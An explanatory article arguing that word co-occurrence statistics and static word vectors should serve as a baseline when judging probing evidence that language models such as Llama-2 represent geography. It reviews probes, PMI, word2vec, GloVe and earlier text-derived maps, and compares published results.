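# Co-occurrence statistics as the null hypothesis for claims that language models represent the world

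## Probes, word vectors and the null hypothesis

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers, which interpretability researchers study to find out what it has learned. In many of their best-known results, a simple formula applied to these numbers recovers a fact that the input did not state, such as the latitude of a named city, the year a person died, or the color of the piece on a square of a game board. Researchers have often concluded from such results that the model represents the world, or even that it contains a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how things are arranged and that the model uses.

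Word co-occurrence is a simpler explanation that should be ruled out first. People who write about Oslo use different words from people who write about Nairobi, and some of the differences follow from where the two cities are. A table of which words appear near which others therefore contains a fair amount of geography. The linguist J. R. Firth summarized the general idea in 1957: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps." If the words that appear near "Oslo" are enough to place the city, then placing it from a language model's internal numbers is weak evidence that the model has a map.

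### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A series of layers then revises these vectors, and at each layer a token's vector can take in information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. A name often spans several tokens, so researchers usually take the activation at its last token, which can include information from the whole name.

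None of the 4,096 numbers carries the label "latitude". To find out whether latitude is in there somewhere, researchers train a probe, a second and much simpler model that takes activations as input and predicts the property. The language model itself stays frozen. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, whose claim to have found maps and timelines in Llama-2 started much of the present debate, used the standard linear version. They ran each of *n* names through the model and stacked the activations into a matrix *A* with one row per name. With the true coordinates in a matrix *Y*, the probe is the set of weights *W* that solves a ridge regression:

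$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared distance between the true and predicted coordinates. The second is a penalty on large weights, scaled by λ. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could fit accidents of the particular names in its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which amounts to hiding each training item in turn and keeping the λ whose probes best predict the hidden items. To predict a latitude, the trained probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results.

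What counts is how well this works on names that the probe has not seen, so researchers split the items beforehand into a training set and a test set. For numerical properties the usual test score is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for a test item, $\hat y_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the mean. Perfect prediction scores 1 and always guessing the mean scores 0. A probe that does worse than guessing the mean scores below 0, which sometimes happens when the test items lie far from anything in training. It is easy to overestimate a probe's accuracy from R² because R² is based on squared errors. At an R² of 0.5 the typical (root-mean-square) error is still 71% of what guessing the mean would give, and at 0.9 it is 32%.

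Yes-or-no properties, such as whether a sentence describes pain, need a different score. A common probe subtracts the mean activation over other sentences from the mean over pain sentences, then scores each new sentence by how far its activation points in the resulting direction. The AUC is the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random sentence of the other kind. If two pain sentences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other sentences score 0.5 and 0.1, the pain sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

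### Available is not the same as used

A good score on the test set shows that a simple formula can recover the property from an activation, but not that the language model uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces the problem to training the two models separately. The probe is trained on the activations after the original model has been trained, and the original model's task plays no part in the probe's score.

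Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest of these networks with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and accuracy was about the same (82.4%) after training on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with, rather than from training on the task. When the networks started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense in the simplest network fell from 83.7% to 60.1%.

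More recent work changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into thousands of separate features, to rank features by how much the probe relied on them. They also ranked the features by how strongly the model's own true-or-false answer depended on them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. This is one probe on one model, so the exact overlap may not carry over to others.

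Activations can also influence a model's answer even when a probe reads the relevant information from them poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for some middle-layer activations in image models that count objects. It also reports that a probe can read the count well from final-layer activations, which have almost no influence on the answer. Gurnee and Tegmark write that good probe performance does not imply that the model uses what the probe finds, and they added some interventions for that reason.

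So a probe result on its own shows what information is available. If a system has learned only from text, the first place to look for the source of that information is the text's statistics.

### Counting the company a word keeps

The simplest such statistic is a co-occurrence count: slide a window of a few words along a body of text and record which words fall inside it together. Raw counts are a poor measure of association, though, because common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks brought into language research in 1990, corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce:

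$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \ln \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \ln \frac{\#(w,c)\cdot N}{\#(w)\cdot \#(c)}$$

The symbol # stands for a count and *N* for the total number of observations. Suppose that out of a million windows of text, "Oslo" appears in 1,000, "fjord" in 500 and both together in 50. If the two words occurred independently, "fjord" would appear in one of every 2,000 "Oslo" windows, the same rate as in the text as a whole, and the two would share 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 windows on average. They actually share 50, which is 100 times as many, so the PMI is ln 100, about 4.6. If "the" appears in 900,000 of the windows and shares 900 with "Oslo", it shares eighteen times as many as "fjord" does, but that is exactly the number expected by chance, so the PMI is ln 1 = 0.

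PMI handles rare and unseen pairs badly. A word that occurs only once in the million windows, beside "Oslo", gets a PMI of 6.9 with "Oslo" from that single observation. A pair that never occurs together gets a PMI of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. The usual fix for the second problem is positive PMI, which sets every negative value to 0. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, offer an intuition for why this loses so little: people readily connect "Canada" with "snow", but rarely think about the lack of a connection between "Canada" and "desert".

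The PMI values of "Oslo" with every word in the vocabulary form a vector. The vector for "Bergen" will have high values for many of the same words ("fjord", "Norwegian", "ferry"), even if the two names never appear in the same window. A linear probe trained on such vectors can learn to raise its latitude estimate for "fjord" and lower it for "monsoon". It could place a fair number of cities roughly correctly this way.

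### From counts to word vectors

These vectors are too long to be practical. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, taken from English Wikipedia, had 189,533 words, so each word's vector had 189,533 PMI values, most of them empty. A static embedding compresses each vector, typically to 300 numbers, and a word keeps the same embedding wherever it appears.

The best-known method for learning word vectors is word2vec. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes its skip-gram version, which gives every word a vector and adjusts the vectors until each word's vector is good at predicting the words around it. Computing a prediction over the full vocabulary at every step would be very slow, so the paper replaces it with an easier task called negative sampling. For each pair of words that appeared together, the program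 makes up *k* fake pairs by keeping one word and drawing the other at random. It then trains the vectors so that the dot product of a pair's vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is high for real pairs and low for fake ones. On large bodies of text, a *k* of 2 to 5 is enough. The training data doesn't label capital cities, yet the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

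Word2vec never builds a table of PMI values, and for a while it was unclear what its vectors contained. Levy and Goldberg worked it out in 2014. Each word has one vector as a word and another as a context for other words. Call the dot product of a word and a context *x*, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Collecting every term of the training objective that involves this one pair gives

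$$\ell(x) = \#(w,c)\,\ln\sigma(x) \;+\; k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{N}\,\ln\sigma(-x)$$

The first part comes from the real pairs and the second from the expected number of fakes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of *x*:

$$x = \ln\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot N}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)} - \ln k = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \ln k$$

In the Oslo example, the text contains 50 real pairs of "Oslo" and "fjord". With *k* = 5, random drawing adds 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 fake ones. A program that has to tell real from fake should put the odds at 20 to 1 in favor of real. The logarithm of those odds, ln 20, is 3.0, which equals the PMI of 4.6 minus ln 5. Since this holds for every pair at once, the word vectors and context vectors multiply out to the whole PMI table, shifted by a constant. Skip-gram with negative sampling therefore implicitly factorizes a shifted PMI matrix.

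The result is exact only when the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. At practical lengths, word2vec can only approximate these values, and it does so most closely for frequent pairs. For *k* = 5, Levy and Goldberg found that the training objective ended 39% away from its optimum with 100 numbers per word and 7% away with 1,000. Probing depends on which patterns survive this compression. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a later result that embeddings of this kind keep the largest eigenmodes of a matrix very close to PMI. These eigenmodes are the broad patterns that run through the statistics of many words at once, and region and era are plausibly among them.

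GloVe, from Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, reaches a similar place by a more direct route. It starts from the table of counts $X_{ij}$, the number of times word *j* appears near word *i*, and fits vectors to the logarithms of the counts by weighted least squares:

$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\big(w_i^\top \tilde w_j + b_i + \tilde b_j - \ln X_{ij}\big)^2$$

The function *f* gives rare pairs less weight and stops growing at a count of 100, so that neither noise nor very common words dominate the fit. The terms $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ can absorb each word's overall frequency, which leaves the dot product close to PMI. Pennington and colleagues motivate the design with "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". The ratio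 is close to 1 for "water", which is related to both, and for "fashion", which is related to neither. The ratios reflect a physical fact about the two substances, and GloVe turns such ratios into differences between vectors.

Both kinds of vector are free to download and take almost no computing power to use. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) provides updated GloVe vectors, one set trained on 11.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire and another on 220 billion tokens, mostly web text and Reddit. The age of the vectors can matter in a comparison with a recent language model, because older sets lack newer words. The 2014 GloVe release, for example, has no vector for "covid".

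### The hypothesis and its rivals

The null hypothesis is that fixed word associations are enough to explain a probe's success on a language model's activations.

Testing the null hypothesis means running the same probing experiment on the model's activations and on static word embeddings, with the same items, training and test split, type of probe and scoring method. A name of several words is usually represented by the average of the words' vectors. The score on the embeddings is the co-occurrence baseline. If, hypothetically, a probe reached an R² of 0.8 on activations and 0.6 on word vectors, then a score of 0.6 would require no language model, and any argument for a world model would have to rest on the difference or on other evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applies this procedure to four published claims, about places, dates, pain and emotion, and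 proposes it as a standard check on any probing result. Where the model's input is not made of words, as with the moves of a board game, the baseline has to use the closest equivalent statistics.

This is an unusual use of the term "null hypothesis". In a statistics textbook, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect, and a test measures how often chance alone would produce data at least as extreme as those observed. For a latitude probe, this means an R² of about 0. With thousands of test cities, even a weak probe is enough to reject that null, but the rejection teaches us little because hardly anyone doubts that activations carry some information about location. The co-occurrence null is a rival explanation for the probe's success. It predicts a score, often far above zero, that anyone can measure using word vectors. A p-value still helps in deciding whether the gap between the model's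 score and the word vectors' score is real, but the size of the gap matters more, as does what the model gets right that the word vectors get wrong.

Interpretability also has more traditional null hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The 2025 paper ran a similar test on BERT, an early language model, after setting its weights at random. A probe on this untrained network still predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with better-than-trivial accuracy. The paper proposes comparing every finding with the same analysis on a randomized network. This is a stricter standard than chance, but randomizing the weights removes everything the model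 learned from text, including word associations, so a model that had learned only those associations would easily outperform its randomized version.

Random-label controls give each word an arbitrary label to check whether the probe is merely memorizing. They are an even weaker test of world models, because static embeddings contain real information about cities and should pass easily.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tested a version of the co-occurrence null on small models trained on child-directed speech, in which one kind of token stood for things in the surroundings and another for spoken words. It measured how much the presence of a thing helped the model predict its word. Early in training, this benefit tracked how often the two tokens had occurred together, but later it kept growing in ways the counts did not explain. The result counts against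 this version of the null, but a direct count between two tokens captures much less than a full word vector, which also reflects the neighbors shared by words that never occur together.

### Why word vectors set a floor

Gurnee and Tegmark framed their study as a choice between two pictures of a language model. Either it has learned "an enormous collection of superficial statistics", or it has learned coherent, grounded representations that reflect the real world, and they came down on the side of the second. The trouble with the first picture is that it is vague. Without a number for how far superficial statistics can go, almost any impressive probe score looks like evidence against them. Barenholtz's proposal is to let static embeddings stand in for that side of the contrast, since they consist of corpus statistics and involve no processing of the input beyond looking up vectors and averaging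 them. (Whether the two pictures really exclude each other is a further dispute.)

Static word vectors are a weak stand-in for co-occurrence statistics in general, which affects how to read every comparison with a language model. A static embedding has one vector for "sharp", whether the phrase is "a sharp pain" or "a sharp suit". Averaging the vectors for the words in a name discards their order and blends their separate meanings, which may not combine into the meaning of the name. Mikolov and colleagues give the example of "Air Canada", whose meaning can't be worked out from "air" and "Canada". The GloVe vectors that Barenholtz used were trained on 6 billion tokens, against 2 trillion for Llama-2, and they give the probe 300 numbers per item, against 4,096 from the smallest Llama-2. A system that used only co-occurrence statistics, but drew them from more text and took context into account,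 would presumably score higher.

Static word vectors give a lower bound on what word associations can do. When they match a language model on a test, the test did not require anything more than associations, although the model may still have something more. A language model that beats them has not refuted the null hypothesis in its general form, because its lead may come from better associations. The two differ in corpus size, training method, architecture, vector length and use of context, and overall scores cannot show which of these differences produced the lead.

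## Maps recovered from text before large language models

Researchers had measured the amount of geographic information in word associations well before anyone probed Llama-2. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) drew rough maps of the United States from newspaper text, using a method that received no coordinates. They hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together."

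### Fifty American cities

Louwerse and Zwaan took 50 of the largest US cities and samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s, each 3 to 5 million words long. They used latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method related to word2vec that also picks up indirect connections between words, because in samples this small, two nearby cities such as Memphis and Nashville may never appear in the same paragraph.

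LSA starts from a table *A* with one row per word and one column per paragraph. For the *New York Times* sample, the table had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. Each cell holds a count of the word in the paragraph, adjusted so that words spread evenly across the whole text matter less. A standard operation called singular value decomposition then splits the table into three:

$$A = U \Sigma V^\top$$

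The diagonal of Σ lists the sizes of the patterns in the table, largest first. Keeping only the 300 largest patterns gives each word a vector of 300 numbers, taken from its row of *U*. As with PMI, cities that appear among similar words get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

The cosines for every pair of cities make a 50-by-50 table of similarities. Louwerse and Zwaan turned this table into a map with multidimensional scaling, which arranges 50 points on a plane so that less similar cities are farther apart and the distances fit the table as closely as possible. They then correlated the points' positions with the cities' true longitudes and latitudes. To compare the whole map with the real one, they used bidimensional regression, which aligns the two as closely as possible and then measures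 how well they agree.

| Source of the map | Longitude | Latitude | Whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, LSA | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times*, LSA | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Los Angeles Times*, LSA | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Web text, direct counts | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The last row is a replication meant to rule out an effect specific to newspapers. Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, so "Memphis" and "Nashville" might look alike only because both appear next to "Tennessee". Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two city names fell within four or five words of each other in a trillion-word collection of web text. The resulting map was about as good as the weaker newspaper maps, but it required 250,000 times as much text.

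These correlations are weak, and even the best whole-map score, 0.53, corresponds to only about 28% of the variance in the cities' positions. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, they did much better on each axis (0.81 and 0.83 for their averaged answers), but scored only 0.56 for the whole map. Still, a few million words of news, mostly about other things, were enough to put American cities in a recognizable order.

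### Which way is north

Multidimensional scaling recovers only relative positions, because distances are all it has to work with. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two points on the recovered map, then for any rotation or mirror image *Q* and any shift *t*,

$$\|(Qx_i + t) - (Qx_j + t)\| = \|x_i - x_j\|$$

A map with Seattle at the bottom right and Miami at the top left fits the similarities just as well as the true one. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that their method could not rule out such a reversal. They got the orientation by comparing their map with the real one.

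Text contains some information about orientation. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, compared the word vectors of 25 European capitals with the vectors for the compass points. They scored each capital's northernness as its cosine with "North" minus its cosine with "South", and did the same for east and west. Across eight languages, true latitude accounted for 24% of the variance in the north–south score, and true longitude for 10% of the variance in the east–west score.

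A linear probe avoids the problem because the coordinates of its training cities specify which way is north. This is one reason probes produce much better-looking maps than scaling does, whether the probes are trained on word vectors or on a language model. In either case, an upright map is no evidence that the vectors themselves distinguish north from south.

### How large the errors are

Much of the error in the 2009 maps came from the method. In *Grounding the Ungrounded* (2014), Recchia and Louwerse reran the LSA experiment on the same cities and newspapers with different settings. Dropping very short documents raised the whole-map correlation to an average of 0.66.

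They did better still by combining PMI with the known locations of some towns. They collected 1,283 American towns with unambiguous names, and for each of the original 50 cities they looked up the *k* towns with the highest PMI. They found a central point among these neighbors, threw out any more than 600 miles from it, and used the average latitude and longitude of the rest as their estimate of the city's location. The correlation with the true map was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on *k*.

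Putting every city at the center of the map gives a baseline for comparing these results. After the best alignment, a map with a correlation of 0.53 has 85% of the baseline's typical (root-mean-square) error, one with 0.66 has 75%, and one with 0.91 has 41%. Recchia and Louwerse caution that the last method used far more text and far more known locations, so its lower error does not show that PMI is better than LSA. Still, a table of PMI values and an average were enough to place American cities fairly accurately, without a neural network.

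The effect extends to fictional places. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) found that co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. People who had read the books and people who had memorized a map placed the cities very similarly, but the text statistics matched the readers' estimates better than those of the people who had memorized the map.

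### Whether the names have to appear together

Nearby cities could end up with similar vectors because writers mention them together or because writers describe them in the same words. To isolate the first explanation, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, used invented maps and an invented language. They placed 20 cities, named A to T, on three maps and wrote a statement for every ordered pair, such as "A north_of B" in one version or "A near_to B" in another. From these 380 statements they built texts of 10,000 statements each. Every pair of cities appeared equally often in half of the texts, while nearby pairs appeared more often in the other half.

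They then tried to recover the maps with LSA, GloVe, positive PMI and a variant of word2vec. When nearby cities appeared together more often, 23 of the 24 attempts produced a map with a correlation between 0.67 and 1.00. When every pair of cities appeared together equally often, 22 of the 24 attempts had correlations below 0.5, none of them statistically significant. The other two reached 0.77 on a map with two clusters of cities, but did not separate the clusters well.

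The evenly sampled texts still describe the map, since they give the direction or rough distance between every pair of cities. Static vectors lose this information by pooling all of a city's sentences. The vector for city A can reflect that A occurs with B and that A occurs with "north_of", but not that B and "north_of" occurred in the same sentence. Avery and colleagues also tested a model that stores every sentence separately. It compares A with B by checking whether both have the same relation to each of the other cities. This model recovered all the maps from the evenly sampled texts, with correlations from 0.83 to 1.00.

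Unlike a static embedding, a language model could use what individual sentences state about where places are. But this does not require a grasp of space, because the model that succeeded was a store of sentences with a rule for comparing them.

The experiment is less informative about ordinary text because its artificial language contains only city names and relation words. It has no words like "fjord" or "monsoon", so shared vocabulary could do little to make up for missing co-occurrences. In real text, the months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed the direct co-occurrences between month names.

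### Which facts word vectors contain

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, ran what would now count as a large probing study, using only word2vec vectors. They took existing vectors of 1,000 numbers each, learned from 100 billion words of news, for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. They tried to predict facts from Freebase, a public database, including 707 numerical attributes of countries, many of them the same quantity in different years. For each attribute, they trained a separate logistic regression on 60% of the countries, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%.

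They scored numerical predictions by rank. If a country's predicted population would put it 10th in the full list but it is really 14th, the error is four places. The normalized rank score is the median of these errors over the test countries, divided by the length of the list. A score of 0 is best, and 0.1 means a median error of four places in a list of 40.

Latitude and longitude had the lowest error of all the numerical groups, 0.07, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the mean. In a list of 250 countries, that is an error of about 18 places instead of 75. For cities, the distances computed from the predicted coordinates correlated at 0.88 with the true distances.

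Cosines between the raw city vectors tracked true distance much less closely, with a correlation of only 0.45 in absolute value, partly because the vectors mix geography with culture. Spanish and German cities, for example, were much farther apart in the vectors than on the ground, and the trained regression corrected this. Some of the regression's remaining errors look like errors of association. It placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, where the better-known Seychelles and Mauritius are, and placed Central American countries too close to South America.

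Gupta and colleagues explained much of the variation between attributes by how "contextually supported" each one is, meaning how far the words around a name reflect the attribute's value. Wealth per person is well supported, since "broadband" and "rich" occur more often near "Luxembourg" than near "India". The score for GDP per person was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for total GDP, which depends heavily on a country's size and is a weaker indicator of conditions there.

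A country's numerical ISO code is a three-digit number that follows roughly alphabetical order, so it has almost nothing to do with what the country is like. The regression scored 0.26 on it, worse than the 0.23 for guessing the mean. Too little data may explain the failures on some other attributes, but not this one, because 220 countries had a code. Telephone calling codes follow geography, although they look just as arbitrary. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African, those beginning with 3 belong to southern and eastern Europe, and those beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe. The regression scored 0.12 on them, better than the 0.27 for guessing the mean.

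The probe for calling codes can work even if the vectors contain nothing about telephones, because information about location is enough. Any probe's high score for one property could likewise come from another property that varies with it.

Contextual support also suggests where a co-occurrence baseline will be hard to beat. Location has a great deal of support, so a language model has to do very well on it before word associations are no longer enough to explain the result. On ISO codes, almost any success would beat the baseline, but it would be weak evidence for a world model, because a text may well contain the sentence "The numeric ISO code for Spain is 724" and a model could memorize it.

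### Word vectors against early language models

Recovering geography from word vectors had become familiar enough that *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) proposed using it to grade the vectors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) directly compared word vectors with language models.

They tested GPT-2 and the "base" and "large" versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They put place names into three plain sentences, such as "She moved to X", and averaged the name's activations over the last four layers. The word2vec vectors had 300 numbers per word. Probes predicted the coordinates and populations of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories, and whether two countries share a border. The table below shows the average errors for city locations in kilometers, with the range for probes trained on shuffled coordinates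 in the last row.

| Vectors | Linear probe | Small neural probe |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT base | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa base | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |
| Shuffled coordinates | 6,870–7,070 | 7,825–8,057 |

Word2vec predicted city coordinates with the smallest error when using the neural probe, and came second to BERT large with the linear probe. Barenholtz describes the language models as no better than word2vec at this task, which is slightly too strong because BERT large did better with the linear probe. On borders, word2vec reached 84.9% accuracy and the language models 80.8 to 87.3%. All five language models predicted city population better than word2vec with the neural probe and worse with the linear probe.

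The comparison was uneven because the word2vec vectors came from more than 100 billion words of news, while BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The extra text may have made up for word2vec's simpler method. All of these maps were also imprecise, since an error of 3,000 kilometers gets the continent right at best. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models had learned limited geography. They also found that the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa placed cities better than the base versions, and took this as a sign that more could be learned from co-occurrence statistics.

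Gurnee and Tegmark later objected that the studies based on text statistics and word vectors covered only "a few hundred well known cities" and found fairly weak correlations. They thought Liétard and colleagues had found so little because their largest model had 345 million parameters, while the largest Llama-2 has about 200 times as many.

The first objection applies to the 50 cities of Louwerse and Zwaan, but not to the 1,645 of Gupta and colleagues or their correlation of 0.88. The second is partly reasonable, since Llama-2 later placed cities far more accurately, but model size cannot explain why word2vec did about as well as the language models of 2021. Gurnee and Tegmark tested Llama-2 on 39,585 places but did not test static word vectors on the same list, so their study could not show how much of the model's accuracy was already available from word associations.

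## Place coordinates in Llama-2 and in static word vectors

Gurnee and Tegmark took their 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The places include cities, natural features and structures ("Los Angeles", "Caspian Sea", "St. Peter's Basilica"), and each has an English Wikipedia article with at least 5,000 views over three years. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer's activations and held out a fifth of the places for testing.

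The probes reached an R² of 0.88 on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, 0.90 with 13 billion and 0.91 with 70 billion. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Nonlinear probes scored at most 0.02 higher. Asking for the coordinates before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score. On narrower lists, probes on the largest model scored 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

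### A map made of country labels

They also described how a probe could get such a score from a model that has no map. Suppose the activations contain a yes-or-no feature for each country, "is in country X", and no other information about location. The probe could then predict latitude by multiplying each feature by that country's latitude and adding up the results.

Take three invented countries, Astria, Belmora and Cordia, with two towns each. Astria's towns lie at latitudes 8° and 12°, Belmora's at 28° and 32°, and Cordia's at 48° and 52°. The feature $x_A$ is 1 for towns in Astria and 0 for all others, and $x_B$ and $x_C$ work the same way for Belmora and Cordia. The probe can use each country's average latitude as its weight:

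$$\hat y = 10x_A + 30x_B + 50x_C$$

Every prediction is then 2° off, so the mean squared error is 4. Always guessing the overall mean of 30° gives a mean squared error of 270.7, so R² is 1 − 4/270.7, or 0.985.

Yet the arrangement of the countries comes entirely from the latitudes the researchers supply in training. The features do not place Belmora between the other two countries, or anywhere else. If the countries swapped locations, a newly trained probe would have different weights and the same score.

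The problem appears when we leave a country out of the probe's training data. Without Cordia's towns, $x_C$ is 0 throughout training and gets a weight of 0, so a lightly penalized probe predicts 20° for Cordia, the average of the two remaining countries.

The outcome changes if Belmora and Cordia share a language and the activations have a feature for it, $x_L$. In training, $x_L$ is 1 only for Belmora's towns, so the ridge penalty splits the weight evenly between $x_B$ and $x_L$:

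$$\hat y = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(50 - 20x_A + 20x_B + 20x_L)$$

This still gives 10° for Astria and 30° for Belmora, but the prediction for Cordia moves north from 20° to 70/3, or 23.3°. The move is in the right direction, but the prediction is still far short of 50°. The activations contain only labels in both cases.

### Holding out countries

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on the real data, training a new probe for each country with all of that country's places held out. They scored the predictions by proximity error. For a given place, this is the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random ones average 0.5. They preferred this measure to distance because an error of 500 km matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

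For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average proximity error rose from 0.071 with the country in the probe's training data to 0.164 with it held out. The smaller models did about the same. Holding out US states raised the error from 0.121 to 0.188, and holding out New York boroughs raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance.

The country result is clearly better than chance. Predictions for a held-out country tended to lie in the right direction from the center of the training data, but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned features for position, and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into human coordinates. They conceded that a hierarchy of membership features that ignores country borders could produce the same pattern. The shared language in the invented example is such a feature, and it also moves the prediction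 for the held-out country in the right direction but not far enough.

A rough calculation suggests that such features would only need to identify the right continent to give a proximity error of roughly 0.164. Europe has about 29% of the places for which GloVe vectors exist. If a probe scattered a held-out European country's places at random over Europe, about half of the predictions for other European places would fall closer to the target than the target's own prediction. These make up about 15% of the whole list, so the proximity error would be about 0.15, plus a little for stray predictions from other continents. The figure is similar for the Americas and lower for the other continents.

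Some later evidence fits the idea of membership features. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extracted 32 location-related directions from the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, and many respond mainly to places in a single US state. However, the method rotates the directions to make each one active on as few places as possible, which biases the results toward features that look like labels.

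### The same places in word vectors

Soon after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared, Ruder wrote in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* that its map was unsurprising given earlier work, and he asked for comparisons with older models. Barenholtz provided one in the latest version of his paper, from October 2026, using the same places and training/test split as Gurnee and Tegmark. Averaged over latitude and longitude, the R² was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for word2vec and 0.59 for fastText, which extends word2vec by also learning vectors for fragments of words. An earlier version of his paper reported values up to 0.87, but on only 100 hand-picked cities.

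For a closer comparison, Barenholtz reran Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, and scored everything on the 6,690 test places that have a GloVe vector. The table gives each result for latitude, then longitude. The within-group correlations measure how well a probe orders places within a continent or country.

| Representation | R² | Within continents | Within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
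| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| word2vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, input vectors averaged over the name | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.82 | – |

The co-occurrence baseline's score is a little over half of Llama-2's, and the gap is too large to be explained by which countries are in the test set. Most of the gap comes from how Llama-2's layers process the name. Llama-2 still scored 0.86 and 0.87 after Barenholtz compressed its activations to 300 numbers, so vector length doesn't explain the gap. The way a name's tokens combine doesn't explain it either, because averaging Llama-2's own input vectors over the name did about as well as word2vec.

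The last row is an oracle that is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It scores higher than every version of Llama-2. The construction with country labels is therefore a practical concern, since correct labels alone would produce a higher R² than anyone has obtained from these models. The comparison is unfair to Llama-2, which has to work out the country from the name, but it shows that R² on this list mostly measures how well a probe sorts places by country.

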